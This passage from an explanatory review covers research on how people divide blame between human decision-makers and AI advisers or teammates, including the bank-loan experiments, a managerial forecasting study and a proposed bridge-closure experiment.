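The gap was larger in four experiments on bank loans, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). The 1,801 participants read about a pair who processed loan applications together and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The pair was either two humans or a human and an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated which of them had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the human being rated.

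| Experiment | Participants | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Participant is in the team | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2. Someone else is, serious harm | 602 (both versions) | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2. Someone else is, minor harm | | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3. Participant is in the team | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4. Someone else is | 601 (both versions) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
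| 4. Participant is in the team | | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate. (The paper gives two figures for serious harm in the second experiment.) People also took more responsibility themselves, although in the first experiment they assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how independently each teammate seemed able to act. In the second experiment, the human's share of responsibility rose by 12.2 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to match the blame they had already assigned. Neither the impression that the AI had a mind nor threats to participants' self-worth explained the effect.

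Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the right answer, because the story gave no reason to blame either teammate. But if people assume that employees can usually override a bank's software, giving the employee a larger share of the blame is a reasonable guess. It becomes an error, and an example of the moral crumple zone, if they stick to it after learning that the employee couldn't override the software. Because participants weren't told who had the final say, the results don't show whether they were making a reasonable guess or blaming the employee out of unfair habit.

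The AI was also a teammate rather than an adviser, and all four experiments were about bank loans. The researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses or analysis plans. The effect appeared in every experiment, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not apply to an official who receives a recommendation and decides alone.

### Why the results can look opposed

These papers seem to disagree about whether AI advice protects people from blame, makes no difference, or increases their responsibility, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In the medical experiments, participants judged whether a decision was reasonable. Leib and colleagues measured what people would pay to punish a decision, and Nyilasy and colleagues asked people how to divide responsibility between two parties.

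A decision-maker's share of the blame can change even when nobody's opinion of them does. Suppose an observer thinks the official deserves 6 points of blame for the damaged bridge, whoever gave the advice. The observer would give a careless human engineer 4 points but a faulty AI system only 2, because the AI seems less free to choose. The official's share is then 60% with the engineer and 75% with the AI. That difference of 15 percentage points is larger than in any of the bank experiments, yet the observer would punish the official equally in both cases.

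Shares also don't show changes in the total amount of blame. If serious harm doubled everyone's blame, the official would go from 6 points to 12 and the engineer from 4 to 8, but the official's share would still be 60%. This may be why the seriousness of the harm had no significant effect in the second bank experiment, so that result doesn't show that people ignored how serious the harm was. Because responsibility is not a fixed sum, a slider that forces people to divide it can't show a council how much each party has to answer for.

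How much responsibility people assign to an AI also depends on what it is compared with. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned less responsibility to an AI teammate than to a human one. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* summarises research that compared AI-powered car warning systems with ordinary ones. People in that research saw the AI as a tool but still held it partly responsible alongside the driver, even when it only gave advice. Both results can be true if people place an AI system somewhere between an ordinary instrument and a colleague. An official might then seem less responsible after replacing a river gauge with an AI system, but more responsible after replacing an engineer with the same system.

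### Taking advice as cover

People who make decisions may anticipate how blame will be assigned and choose their advisers accordingly. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgment task and then offered them advice. Participants took more advice from those with more experience than themselves, as people trying to be accurate would. But experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and the researchers concluded that they were sharing responsibility when mistakes were serious. This inference is indirect, because people with no wish to share responsibility might also want more help when a mistake would be serious.

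A more direct test gave some managers a way to avoid justifying a bad forecast. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland how many walking frames a company should produce. Each received a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system. The forecasts were identical and deliberately bad, made with a method that lags behind growing sales. Managers earned more for accurate forecasts. If they missed by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification. In half of the versions, however, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged did not have to write the justification.

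With a human expert, this exemption roughly halved the managers' corrections, from 5.05% of the forecast to 2.76%. With the AI system, corrections did not shrink, averaging 5.18% without the exemption and 5.99% with it. Managers therefore seemed willing to use bad advice as an excuse only when it came from a human, even though the experiment offered the same protection for both. Those who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI corrected it less, but the researchers measured this comfort rather than assigning it, so it may not be the cause.

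The evidence is weak. Only 143 of the 225 managers passed the comprehension questions, and the four groups had between 23 and 44 members. The difference between human and AI advisers just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Managers who had a human expert and the exemption had a higher average forecast error (18.4% instead of 17.0%), but a gap that size could easily be chance. The highest possible payment was about €1.92, so managers had little financial incentive to be accurate.

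Still, the exemption is the same bargain that the control-room official would face if only rejections required a written report.

*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) looked at an earlier step, the choice of adviser. In hypothetical medical and financial decisions, 806 participants considered human advisers more responsible than algorithms, and this influenced which adviser they preferred. Some participants read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser. The disclaimer reduced the responsibility they assigned to human advisers but not to algorithms, perhaps because participants assigned algorithms less to begin with. Participants rated the advisers before choosing, which may have prompted some to think about responsibility when they otherwise wouldn't have.

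People who choose a human adviser because they expect more protection from blame may be mistaken. The evaluators in Leib and colleagues' experiment punished a selfish choice equally after human and AI advice, and mock jurors were more lenient towards physicians whose AI system had agreed with them. A manager's superiors might react differently. But an official who chooses a human expert over a more accurate AI system only to have someone to blame would be accepting worse advice for a benefit that may not exist.

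### An experiment that would separate the questions

None of these experiments varied the quality of the advice, the outcome and the decision-maker's authority separately. The bridge case could be used for one that does. In every version, the system reports a 2% chance of damage and recommends keeping the bridge open, and the official keeps it open. Three things change:

- The system uses either current data or last year's river levels, and the official has no way to notice the difference.
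- The official either has the power to close the bridge or must follow the system under a rule that the council adopted.
- The bridge survives, the storm damages it, or participants don't learn what happened.

This makes 12 versions, and each participant would read only one. They would learn where the data came from and what the official could see, so the outcome would give them no new information about either. They would then answer three questions on separate scales, rather than divide a fixed amount of blame between the official and the system.

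| Question | What the answer should depend on | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| How good was the advice? | Which data the system used | The rating falls because the storm damaged the bridge |
| Should the official have to justify keeping the bridge open? | Whether the official could have closed it | People demand less justification because the advice was good |
| How much blame does the official deserve? | What the official could have known and done | Blame rises with the damage, or with a fault that the official could not have noticed |

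The middle row tests for the mistake that the medical experiments can't detect. A participant could think the official's decision was entirely reasonable and still want the official to explain it. If participants were less likely to want an explanation when the advice was good, they would be treating the quality of the advice as if it settled who was accountable. If they were just as likely to want one when the official had no power to close the bridge, they would be making the opposite mistake by holding the official to account for a decision the council had already made.

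With 100 people for each version, 600 would read about an official with authority and 600 about one without it. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is smaller than the smallest effect in the bank experiments. Researchers could then repeat all 12 versions with a human engineer instead of the AI system. Suppose participants blamed the engineer more than the AI but blamed the official equally in both cases. The official's share of the blame would then be larger with the AI because people blamed the AI less, not because they judged the official more harshly.
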